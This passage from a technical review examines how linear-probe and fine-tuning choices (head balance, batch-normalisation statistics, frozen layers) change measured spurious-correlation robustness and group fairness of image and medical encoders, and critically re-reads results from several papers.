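$$b=\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i),\qquad s=\mathrm{acc}_i(f,c_i)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)$$

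When b and s are added, the term acc_o(f, c_o) cancels, which leaves ρ = s + b.

### Two cues that always agree

The MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a plane. In the original data a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane, so either half of the image gives the answer. The shifted data pair them at random, and the head has to classify the photograph. CdSprites likewise uses three shapes, each with its own colour in the original data and a random colour in the shifted data. The table gives averages, in percent, for each kind of encoder. The first two accuracy columns follow from the published values of b and s.

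| Task | Encoder | Original images, original head | Shifted images, original head | Shifted images, retrained head | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane | Self-supervised | 99.8 | 51.3 | 86.1 | 34.8 | 13.7 |
| | Autoencoder | 99.9 | 50.6 | 79.9 | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| | Supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 47.6 |
| Shape | Self-supervised | 100.0 | 33.4 | 82.7 | 49.3 | 17.3 |
| | Autoencoder | 100.0 | 33.4 | 52.5 | 19.1 | 47.5 |
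| | Supervised | 100.0 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 10.7 | 56.0 |

With the original head, all the encoders score at chance on the shifted images, which is 50% for two classes and 33% for three. Retraining the head shows that the self-supervised encoders had kept most of the information about the photographs, while the supervised one had kept almost none that a linear head could use.

The choice of head may also explain why Shi and colleagues disagree with Robinson and colleagues (2021), who concluded that contrastive methods cannot avoid shortcuts of this kind. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the head, which the earlier paper did not train on shifted data. Their own results fit this explanation, since their self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one by only 0.6 points on the photographs when they used the original head.

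However, b and s do not measure the accuracy lost because of the head and the encoder, respectively. The supervised encoder has a tiny b because its representation contains almost no information that a better linear head could use, not because its original head was good. And s includes the effect of a change in the task. On the original images a head can use the digit, which is easy to classify, but on the shifted images it has to recognise a car or a plane, which would lower accuracy somewhat even with an excellent encoder.

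The contrast between supervised and self-supervised encoders also depends on the correlation being perfect. When Shi and colleagues weakened the link between colour and shape to a correlation of 0.75 or less, retrained heads classified the shapes perfectly on both kinds of encoder. A few counterexamples in the training data were enough for the supervised network to learn shape as well as colour. Data about people usually contain some counterexamples, so the result for perfect correlation may have little relevance to them.

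### Tissue scans and satellite images

Shi and colleagues repeated the test on two realistic datasets. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer. FMoW contains satellite images from five regions of the world, and the task is to name the type of building or land use. They retrained the heads on a tenth of the shifted test set and scored them on the rest. For FMoW, the scores are worst-group accuracies.

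| Dataset | Encoder | Original images, original head | Shifted images, original head | Shifted images, retrained head | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Self-supervised | 91.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| | Autoencoder | 86.7 | 55.2 | 86.9 | 31.7 | −0.2 |
| | Supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| FMoW | Self-supervised | 38.7 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| | Autoencoder | 27.8 | 15.5 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
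| | Supervised | 73.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 6.9 | 37.7 |

On the satellite images, the supervised encoder had the highest accuracy for the worst-served group, at 35.6% against 29.6% for the self-supervised encoders, although its shift sensitivity was about four times as high. Shi and colleagues value low sensitivity because it makes performance predictable. But an encoder can also have low sensitivity because it is poor from the start, as the autoencoders are here, and a head that always gives the same answer would have almost no sensitivity. For a user who cares about the worst-served region, accuracy in that region is therefore the more useful measure.

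Retraining the head helped every kind of encoder on both datasets, by 7 to 32 points. Part of this gain is unrelated to spurious correlations, because the retrained head also adapts to other differences in the shifted data, such as a new hospital's staining and scanners. Retraining can also lower the score, because the retrained head has fewer labels to learn from. In one later test, BYOL's retrained head scored 2.2 points below the original.

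That test was one of a series in which Shi and colleagues selected training images to create spurious correlations of known strength. In the strongest version of the satellite data, all images of each type of building or land use came from a single region. With a half-strength correlation, worst-group accuracy was 32.3% for the supervised encoder and 30.0% for the self-supervised ones. At full strength, it fell to 25.7% and 26.9%. The training sets were the same size, so the drops came from the stronger correlation, which hurt the supervised encoder more. The difference of about one point at full strength is too small to rank the two kinds of encoder.

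### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace the classifier head to improve worst-group accuracy. They train a whole network on the ordinary labelled data, discard its last layer and freeze the rest. They then fit a logistic regression to the network's representations of a small held-out set, which has equal numbers of examples from every combination of label and spurious attribute. A penalty pushes many of the new head's weights to exactly zero. To use more of the data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

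The experiments used two image datasets and two text datasets. Waterbirds consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. The MultiNLI task is to classify how two sentences are related, and negation words often accompany contradictions. The CivilComments task is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and the label is linked to mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data.

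| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, retrained head | Average, original head | Average, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

With the same frozen encoder, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was therefore 47% or 88%, depending only on the head. The retrained heads came close to Group DRO, which trains the entire network with extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO reached 88.9% on CelebA and 91.4% on Waterbirds.

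Average accuracy fell on all four datasets because the spurious attribute helps predict the label in data that resemble the training set. On CelebA, a user whose data have the same composition as the training set loses four points of average accuracy but gets far better results for the smallest group.

These encoders had an advantage because they started from networks already trained on ImageNet or on large collections of text. One of them, trained on Waterbirds without any birds on the "wrong" background, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4%. Its worst-group accuracy rose to 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. But the network had already learned a great deal about birds from ImageNet before it was trained on Waterbirds.

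Without such a start, the results agree with those of Shi and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks. A balanced head could recover the photograph's class almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone when the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it predicted the label in all of them.

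Retraining only the head also has a limited effect on ordinary networks. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet follows the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Training a new head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### What balancing the labels does to a head

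The log-odds formula from the previous section shows why the head's training data matter so much on CelebA. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 71,629 other women, but only 1,387 blond men and 66,874 other men. The odds of being blond are therefore 0.32 for a woman and 0.021 for a man, a ratio of about 15. If the representation encodes gender, the head learns to classify a man as blond only when the evidence is about 15 times stronger than it would need to be for a woman.

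Take two people, a woman and a man, whose hair features would justify a 90% probability of "blond" if all groups were equally common. Under the same simplifying assumption as in the previous section, an ideal head would give them these probabilities:

| Head's training data | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 74% | 16% |
| As many blond people as others | 94% | 52% |
| Equal numbers in all four groups | 90% | 90% |

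The middle row shows results for training data balanced by class but not by group. This balancing removes the classifier's general bias against predicting "blond" but leaves the 15-fold difference between women and men.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested retraining the head on class-balanced data, which requires no group labels. Averaged over the same four datasets, this achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group-balanced retraining, compared with 76% when they balanced neither classes nor groups. The difference was larger on CelebA, as the calculation would suggest, with worst-group accuracy of 73.7% for balanced classes and 87.0% for balanced groups.

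LaBonte and colleagues also split the training data in two, trained a network on one part, and retrained its head on the other with balanced classes. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over training on all the data at once, although both parts had the same shortage of minority groups. They called this improvement a "free lunch" and had no explanation for it.

### Why retraining works

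In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why the method works. They first suspected that training squeezes all the representations of a class into nearly a single point, dominated by the majority group, and that a head trained on unseen images escapes this effect. But in their measurements, the representations did not collapse to points even after more than three times the usual training. The second part of the hypothesis, that gradient descent leads the new head to the boundary with the widest margin, also failed, because the heads approached that boundary extremely slowly and a group's margin was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

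The better explanation is the difference in group balance between the network's training data and the head's. Hill and colleagues varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for each stage, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining the head improved worst-group accuracy substantially only if the head's data were better balanced than the network's, and lowered it if they were worse balanced. With equally imbalanced data and no class balancing, the retrained heads did no better than the original networks on any of the four datasets.

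Most of the improvement from retraining the head thus disappears. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues had retrained the head on images from the validation set, where land birds are split almost evenly between land (467) and water (466). In the training set, the split is 3,498 to 184. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had balanced the classes in a way that harms ordinary training, so they compared the retrained head with a weak baseline. Some methods balance the groups without group labels by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong, which often belong to minority groups.

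The group composition of the classifier's training data is a setting in linear evaluation, like the learning rate, and researchers should report it. Two laboratories could evaluate the same encoder on Waterbirds and reach opposite conclusions about its reliance on backgrounds if one trained the classifier on the training set and the other trained it on the validation set.

### Self-supervised encoders that a balanced head cannot fix

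Kirichenko and colleagues used supervised encoders, whereas Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (*Views Can Be Deceiving*, 2024) used self-supervised ones. They trained SimSiam encoders from random weights on five datasets with spurious correlations, then trained linear heads on group-balanced data. The heads still performed poorly on some groups. Worst-group accuracy was 77.5% for predicting blond hair on CelebA but only 48.3% on Waterbirds, where random guessing would give 50%.

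They also tried balancing the data used to train the encoder. One version discarded images from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, and another repeated images from the smaller groups. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy in percentage points, and every result uses a balanced head. The last column shows LateTVG, a training method they propose.

| Dataset | Ordinary SimSiam | Discarding images | Repeating images | LateTVG |
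|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | +0.3 | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Coloured digits | 75.4% or 80.7% | −10.6 | −5.3 | +2.4 |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | +3.9 | +2.7 | +37.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | −14.4 | −19.4 | +18.0 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | +0.5 | −0.3 | +8.0 |

Balancing the encoder's training data had no consistent benefit and sometimes did serious harm. Discarding images leaves fewer to learn from, which could explain some of the losses, but repeating images removes none. The small changes may well be noise. Hamidieh and colleagues report two baselines for the coloured digits, one for the balancing experiments and one for LateTVG, that differ by 5.3 points.

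Their explanation is that the random alterations used in self-supervised training obscure differences between objects more than differences between backgrounds. They trained classifiers to tell two groups of altered images apart and used the error rate to measure how easily the alterations make one group look like the other. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% when the groups showed different birds on the same kind of background and 11.2% when they showed the same kind of bird on different backgrounds. Cropping probably contributes, since a crop can miss most of the bird and still show water.

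In the graph that HaoChen and colleagues use, this amounts to stronger links between images with the same background. Let α be the strength of a link between groups that share a background but not a class, β the strength if they share a class but not a background, γ if they share neither, and ρ the strength within a group. With four equally large groups, contrastive training produces one feature for the background and one for the bird, whose sizes are proportional to

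$$\sqrt{\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma}$$

The background feature is larger whenever α exceeds β, so a biased head with a penalty on large weights would tend to use the background, which needs smaller weights. Balancing the groups would not help, because they are already equal in this calculation.

This model explains a biased head's mistakes better than a balanced head's. When the labels are balanced, the background doesn't predict the label, so using it doesn't help the head classify the birds, however large the feature is. A worst-group accuracy of 48% with a balanced head suggests that the encoder had learned little about the birds that a linear head could use. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, very few for training an encoder from random weights. Hamidieh and colleagues contrast their results with last-layer retraining on supervised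 networks, but the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved on Waterbirds came from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison therefore cannot show that self-supervision caused the low accuracy.

These results are also consistent with the good scores of self-supervised encoders on MNIST-CIFAR. Shi and colleagues altered the digit and the photograph separately before joining them, so no crop could remove the photograph and leave only the digit.

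LateTVG gives better evidence that the encoder matters. It passes one of the two views through a copy of the encoder in which the smallest weights of the last layers are set to zero. This discourages the encoder from relying on whatever those layers learn most easily. When the heads were trained on balanced data, worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 42.3% without LateTVG and 79.6% with it. Hamidieh and colleagues then varied the share of minority groups in the head's training data on the same dataset. LateTVG's encoder did better unless minority examples were extremely scarce, so its advantage did not depend on one particular head. The scores are for each method's best settings, so they may overstate the performance of both.

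### A robust network with a fresh head

The opposite experiment takes an encoder from a network that performs well across groups and trains a new head on biased data. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) did this for the blond-hair task on CelebA, using supervised ResNet-18 networks. One had ordinary training, another used Group DRO, and a third used JTT, which trains a network twice and gives extra weight the second time to images the first network got wrong.

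They also tested a penalty, BFR, which brings men and women with the same label closer together in the representation. With μ_{c,1} and μ_{c,0} for the average representations of men and women in class c, C for the number of classes and d for the number of features, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{BFR}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\rVert^2}{d}$$

It is zero when the representations meet the group-mean condition that the theory of linear heads suggested for equalised odds. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over three runs.

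| Encoder's training | Its own head | Fresh head, balanced data | Fresh head, biased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 83.3% | 40.0% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 81.3% | 36.5% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Ordinary with BFR | 54.6% | 81.3% | 44.6% |
| JTT with BFR | 82.2% | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| Group DRO with BFR | 88.0% | 84.4% | 64.1% |

Group DRO's network had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own head. With a new head trained on biased data, its accuracy was 40.7%, almost the same as the ordinary network's. When the new heads were trained on balanced data, the difference between the two networks was again within the variation between runs. Someone who chose the Group DRO encoder for its 86.3% and trained a new head on ordinary labeled data would therefore have gained almost nothing over the ordinary encoder.

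Deng and colleagues describe the comparison between the balanced and biased heads as "a protocol stress test, not a causal decomposition". They warn against treating the difference in scores as the effect of biased data, because the two heads also had different solvers. They fitted the balanced head with L-BFGS, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature, and the biased head with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

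The balanced head also learned from validation images, while the biased head learned from images on which the encoder had already trained. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining a head on images the network has already seen works considerably worse than using held-out images. Some of the 40-point difference for Group DRO could therefore come from the solver or from the reused images. Hill and colleagues isolate the effect of balance better by changing the group proportions while holding the amount of data constant.

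The warning applies less to comparisons within a column, where every encoder had the same procedure. BFR raised Group DRO's score with the biased head by 23 points, well beyond the variation between runs, so the penalty did change the encoder. The scores with balanced heads differed little, at 81.3% and 84.4%, and the second had a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

Even with BFR, the biased head stayed 20 points below the balanced one. Groups with equal average features can still differ in other ways that a head can use, and linear probes still predicted gender with 72% accuracy. Class imbalance also contributes, because only 15% of the people in the training set are blond. An ideal head trained on this set predicts "blond" only when the features would give a probability above 85% on class-balanced data. It would miss many blond men and many blond women even if the representation contained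 no information about gender.

BFR did not reliably help on a different task. Deng and colleagues froze the same encoders and trained biased heads to recognise smiles. BFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for Group DRO. It lowered worst-group accuracy for JTT, from 71.3% to 68.0%, and for two of the other four training methods.

### The case for reporting both heads

A successful balanced head proves that the information needed for better decisions is available to a linear rule. A failure is less conclusive, because the head may have had too few examples or a poor learning rate, or the information may be in a form that only a non-linear head can use. Balanced heads therefore set a lower bound on what an encoder allows, and training a better head can raise it.

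How a deployed head behaves depends on its developer's labels, the proportions of the groups in them, the penalty and the decision threshold, so neither outcome predicts it. A head trained on biased data is a good guide to a deployed head only if the developer's data are biased in a similar way.

Using only one kind of head can also hide large differences between encoders. On MNIST-CIFAR, the self-supervised and supervised encoders scored 51.3% and 50.7% with biased heads, but 86.1% and 51.5% with balanced heads. On CelebA with balanced heads, Group DRO's encoder scored about the same with and without BFR, but with biased heads the two versions differed by 23 points.

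Few developers know which groups the people in their data belong to, so a balanced head may be unrealistic. This is a good reason to report the biased head as well. The balanced head is still worth reporting because, if it closes the gap, collecting a few hundred labelled examples from the smallest group may be a cheaper remedy than training a new encoder.

A fair comparison needs the same solver, the same pool of held-out images and the same number of examples for both heads, so that only the proportions differ. A third head trained on balanced classes but unbalanced groups would show how much of the change comes from class balance alone. These experiments take little compute because the encoder processes each image only once.

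The size of the smallest group limits these experiments. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, so a balanced training set can have at most 728 images, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. A biased set of the same size, with the proportions of the original training data, would contain about six blond men. The choice of those six could change the head noticeably, so both heads need to be trained on repeated draws. The test set has only 180 blond men, so even a fixed head's accuracy on them would be uncertain by about five points either way at 88%. That is precise enough to confirm the 41-point improvement from retraining the head, but not to rank most of the methods compared on this benchmark.

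## Experiments that update the encoder as well

A new head trained on a frozen encoder can use only the information in the encoder's output. Many developers also train part or all of the encoder on their own labels, which changes the representation and may change the gaps between groups. An audit of the frozen encoder helps these developers only if its results still hold after this extra training.

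### Five levels of updating on CelebA

In *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*, Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021) trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on CelebA's 162,770 training photographs, without labels. They then added a linear head to predict all 40 CelebA attributes and fine-tuned the model in five ways, ranging from updating only the head to updating the whole network. The three intermediate ways also update the running statistics of the batch normalisation layers, either alone, with the layers' learned scales and shifts, or with the skip connections, which carry a block's input around it.

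Each attribute serves both as a task and as a way of splitting people into two subgroups. One combination, for example, is recognising hats in blurry photographs and in sharp ones. Leaving out the pairs in which both attributes are the same gives 40 × 39 = 1,560 combinations. For each, Ramapuram and colleagues computed the F1 score in both subgroups, which counts misses and false alarms together:

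$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The lower of the two scores is the worst-subgroup F1, and the difference between them is the gap. The table gives the median over all 40 ways of splitting people, then the results for the split by baldness.

| What the labels train | Worst-subgroup F1, median | Worst-subgroup F1, bald or not | Gap, bald or not |
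|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Head, with updated running statistics | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus scales and shifts | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Head and skip connections, with updated statistics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Whole network | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Whole network, without self-supervised training | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

In the split by baldness, the lower score rose from 0.43 to 0.69, mostly because both subgroups improved. Adding the gap to the lower score gives roughly the average for the better-served subgroup, which rose from 0.49 to 0.73. Both subgroups gained about 25 points, and the gap between them shrank by two. Across all 40 splits, the median gap was 0.04 for the frozen encoder and 0.03 to 0.04 after updating. The gap between people with and without lipstick grew from 0.00 to 0.02 when the statistics changed.

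The paper's headline figures, improvements of 36% for the worst subgroup and 25% for the gap, make the effect on fairness sound larger. The 36% is close to the relative difference between the two scores (0.43 is 38% lower than 0.69), and it describes accuracy in the worst subgroup, which can rise without any change in equality. The 25% amounts to about 0.01, a quarter of 0.04.

The published gaps also look too small for the formula. A classifier's overall F1 score always lies between its scores for the two subgroups. For the fully trained network, the split by "big lips" therefore implies an average F1 of at least 0.74 across tasks, while the split by "male" implies at most about 0.66. These bounds cannot both be right, because the two averages share 38 of their 39 tasks. Perhaps tasks with higher scores for men offset tasks with higher scores for women when the gaps were averaged. The worst-subgroup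 scores do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. The score for the "male" split was 0.10 below the one for "big lips" with a frozen encoder and 0.09 below it after full fine-tuning.

Another drawback of F1 as a fairness measure is that it depends on how common positives are. A head that finds 90% of positives and wrongly selects 10% of negatives in both groups satisfies equalised odds, but its F1 score is 0.88 in a group with 40% positives and 0.78 in a group with 20%.

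### Why stored statistics can matter so much

Updating the running statistics does not change the encoder's weights. Ramapuram and colleagues report training 0.35% of the parameters. This matches the head alone, which has 40 × 2,049 = 81,960 of the network's 24 million parameters.

Suppose a feature had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when a batch normalisation layer stored its statistics, but has mean −2 on the images used for the head. If the layer updates its mean, it shifts the feature's mean back to 0. If it keeps the stored mean, about 98% of the values stay negative, and the next step in a ResNet replaces them with zero. A linear head can correct a wrong shift or scale in the last layer, as in the experiments with normalisation before the head, but it cannot recover information lost in an earlier layer. Errors can also build up over about 50 layers.

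It is less clear why the statistics were so far off, because the encoder and the head were trained on the same photographs. One possible cause is SimCLR's heavy cropping and colour distortion, which would give the layers different inputs during pretraining than during head training. Ramapuram and colleagues stress instead that batch normalisation favours large subgroups. If 2% of people are bald, the shared mean is 49 times as far from the bald group's mean as from everyone else's. This could contribute to the gap, but it does not explain the improvement, since the updated statistics come from the same photographs, in which the same 2% of people are bald. Some of the frozen encoder's deficit may also come from a poorly trained head. Ramapuram and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each level and reported the best, without repeated runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the other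 levels mean little.

Researchers also disagree about whether "frozen" covers the batch-normalization statistics. Grill and colleagues fix them, while Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, freeze the weights but let the statistics update. On the CelebA test, that choice changes worst-subgroup F1 by 0.26, nine times as much as all the later levels of training combined.

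### Gradual unfreezing on health and behaviour data

Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) report in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* that self-supervised learning can make models up to 30% fairer with almost no loss of performance. They compared more than 100 models on three time-series datasets. MIMIC-III has intensive-care records for predicting whether a patient will die in hospital, MESA has movement and light readings for telling sleep from waking, and GLOBEM has phone, location and sleep data for detecting depression.

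Yfantidou and colleagues trained a small convolutional encoder with three layers, using a version of SimCLR. They then trained a head with one hidden layer while freezing three, two, one or none of the encoder's layers. Their fairness measure, parity deviation, is |1 − r|, where r is one group's rate divided by another's. They compute it for the selection rate, the false-positive and false-negative rates, and the shares of wrong answers among people the model selects and among those it rejects. The measure depends on which group's rate is the numerator, since a ratio of 2 gives a deviation of 1 but its inverse gives only 0.5.

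The 30% reduction comes from GLOBEM, with the middle layer frozen and the other two trained. The average deviation was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for a supervised network of the same design. The reduction is 26% when calculated from these rounded figures. The table below uses a simple average of the ratios in the paper's detailed results, which gives reductions of 21% for GLOBEM and 2% for MIMIC-III. Yfantidou and colleagues report 13% for MIMIC-III.

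| Dataset | AUROC, all layers frozen | AUROC, middle frozen | AUROC, supervised | Deviation, all layers frozen | Deviation, middle frozen | Deviation, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.657 | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| MESA | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GLOBEM | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.534 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

GLOBEM is a poor basis for the claim because none of the models could reliably detect depression. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which lies inside the 95% intervals of both the supervised and the partly frozen model. A model that guesses treats groups alike in most respects. For people with disabilities, AUROC was 0.61 with the supervised model and 0.32 with the partly frozen one, though the group is so small that the intervals overlap.

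The MIMIC-III results are more useful for judging whether results from a frozen encoder hold when the encoder is also updated. For each attribute, the next table gives the ratio of two groups' selection rates, where the selection rate is the share of patients predicted to die.

| Attribute | All layers frozen | Middle frozen | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| Ethnicity | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
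| Gender | 1.92 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Insurance | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Language | 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.41 |

Training two of the three layers shrank the difference for gender, widened it for age and reversed it for language. Someone auditing only the frozen encoder would have identified gender as the main problem, but language had the largest disparity after training. Some of these disparities are justified. For example, 9.9% of English speakers died compared with 17.5% of other patients, so an accurate model should not select the two groups equally often.

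The evidence is weak for Yfantidou and colleagues' suggestion that freezing the middle layer gives the best balance. On MIMIC-III, they got an AUROC of 0.829 with the middle layer frozen, but 0.695 with a different single layer frozen and 0.745 with none frozen. Such large differences between similar settings may reflect unstable training. On MESA, training every layer worked best, at 0.832.

### Which biases survive fine-tuning

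A fine-tuned model can also keep an association absent from its new training data. Salman and colleagues created one by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict the ImageNet labels, transferred it to other datasets without squares, and then added squares to the test images. When the pretrained weights were frozen, adding the square made many correct predictions wrong on every dataset. Full fine-tuning weakened this effect but did not remove it.

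A linear model shows how this can happen. For one training example x with label y, the gradient of the logistic loss is

$$(\sigma(w^\top x)-y)\,x$$

Every update is therefore a multiple of some training example. If no example has a component in the direction of the yellow square, training never changes the weight in that direction, so the response to the square stays the same.

The obvious remedy is to add the square to the new data at random, so that it predicts nothing. This worked when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, but only partly when they trained just the head. In a more natural test, they trained networks to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA images in which most old people were men and most young people were women, then transferred the networks to 10,000 new photographs with equal numbers in all four age and gender groups. Even after full fine-tuning, these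 networks remained more sensitive to gender than networks first trained on balanced data.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They trained one ResNet-50 to recognise gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces, then fine-tuned every layer on 1,024 photographs for each of 11 new attributes. Starting from the gender network widened the gap between women's and men's false-positive rates for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and made no clear difference for the other seven. The bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly linked to gender and harder to see than gender. With more fine-tuning data, the choice of starting network stopped mattering, at around 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

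Small changes to the fine-tuning data could undo much of the bias. In one test, where women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, a fine-tuned MoCo encoder had an AUROC of 0.88 and a false-positive gap of 46 points. Raising women's share to 30% in the fine-tuning data, but not in the test data, cut the gap to 27 points without lowering AUROC. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and AUROC was 0.85. Reweighting the existing photographs requires no new data but had a smaller effect, leaving a gap of 34 points at 30% and 17 points at 40%.

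Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to the layers that Salman and colleagues froze. This explains the yellow-square result but not the CelebA result, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. The architecture may partly explain the CelebA result. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square test on other networks, all of them showed less of the planted association than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning. The pre-training and fine-tuning tasks on CelebA were also the same, so fine-tuning may have changed little in a network that already did well.

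Training only part of the network also involves a trade-off. *AIM-Fair* (2025), which fine-tunes biased models on synthetic data, found that full fine-tuning improved fairness but lowered accuracy. Training a single block of layers gave the best accuracy among the partial methods, but with worse fairness.

### Tests on transformer encoders

Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance from the features of a single image. These models have no running statistics that can go out of date, so they should not show the largest effect in Ramapuram and colleagues' experiment. The scale of the features can still affect the head. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) raised worst-group accuracy on a frozen DINO transformer by making its features uncorrelated and giving them equal variance.

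The cleanest comparison is between linear heads of the same kind trained before and after the encoder changes. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) makes this comparison on eye scans for CLIP and BLIP-2, another image-text model. Fine-tuning CLIP reduced the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps for ethnicity and language. Fine-tuning BLIP-2, which has the same vision encoder, made both measures worse overall. The results varied so much between runs that neither change is firm evidence.

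Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, found that full fine-tuning usually widened group gaps. For the transformer version of MedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.6%, and the equalised odds gap between men and women rose from 2.3 to 6.8 points. For GLoRIA, which uses a ResNet-50, the gap fell from 2.9 to 1.4 points. But the test set had only 240 images, or about 20 of each sex for each of six diseases. With so few images, a classifier with equal error rates for both sexes would typically show a gap of about 8 points by chance. The baseline was also a zero-shot classifier, so the comparison mixes the effect of training a head with that of changing the encoder.

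In a larger experiment, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept the encoder frozen but made the head much more powerful. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* compares three heads on Rad-DINO, a self-supervised transformer for chest X-rays, using over 33,000 test images. The largest head, which pools information from four layers and has 37.8 million parameters, beat the linear head on all eight diagnostic tasks, raising AUROC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855. The gaps between racial groups shrank for lung lesions but grew for pneumonia. Only the gaps between types of X-ray view shrank fairly consistently as the heads became more powerful. Results from a linear head may therefore not carry over even to another head on the same encoder.

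The dataset may be a better guide to disparities than the encoder. In *FairMedFM*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 11 encoders for classifying medical images and found similar disparities on the same dataset whichever encoder they used. The balance between accuracy and fairness also depended on how they adapted the encoder. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that a CLIP encoder that did better on lighter-skinned people before adaptation did not necessarily do so in a system for answering questions about images.

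There is still little direct evidence on self-supervised transformers. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026), an audit of chest X-ray encoders, lists end-to-end fine-tuning among its open questions.

### When a frozen result is the relevant one

Results from a frozen encoder describe real use when a provider offers the encoder as a fixed feature extractor. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* gives practical reasons for keeping the encoder frozen. A hospital can store each image's representation once and reuse it for every later task without needing the image. A linear head for a yes-or-no task on that paper's encoder has 385 parameters and takes seconds to train on a laptop. A fine-tuned copy of RETFound, an older retinal encoder, has 303 million parameters, and each copy needs its own set of stored representations. Gupta and colleagues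 add that fine-tuning can damage an encoder's general knowledge.

The best encoders also lose little accuracy when frozen. In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, full fine-tuning improved every encoder, but the largest DINOv2 model gained only 0.91 points on average. An average gives little information about gaps between groups.

Even when the feature extractor is fixed, the audit has to match the service. If the encoder uses batch normalisation, its running statistics need to be handled the same way in both, and the head needs to be trained on data like the user's.

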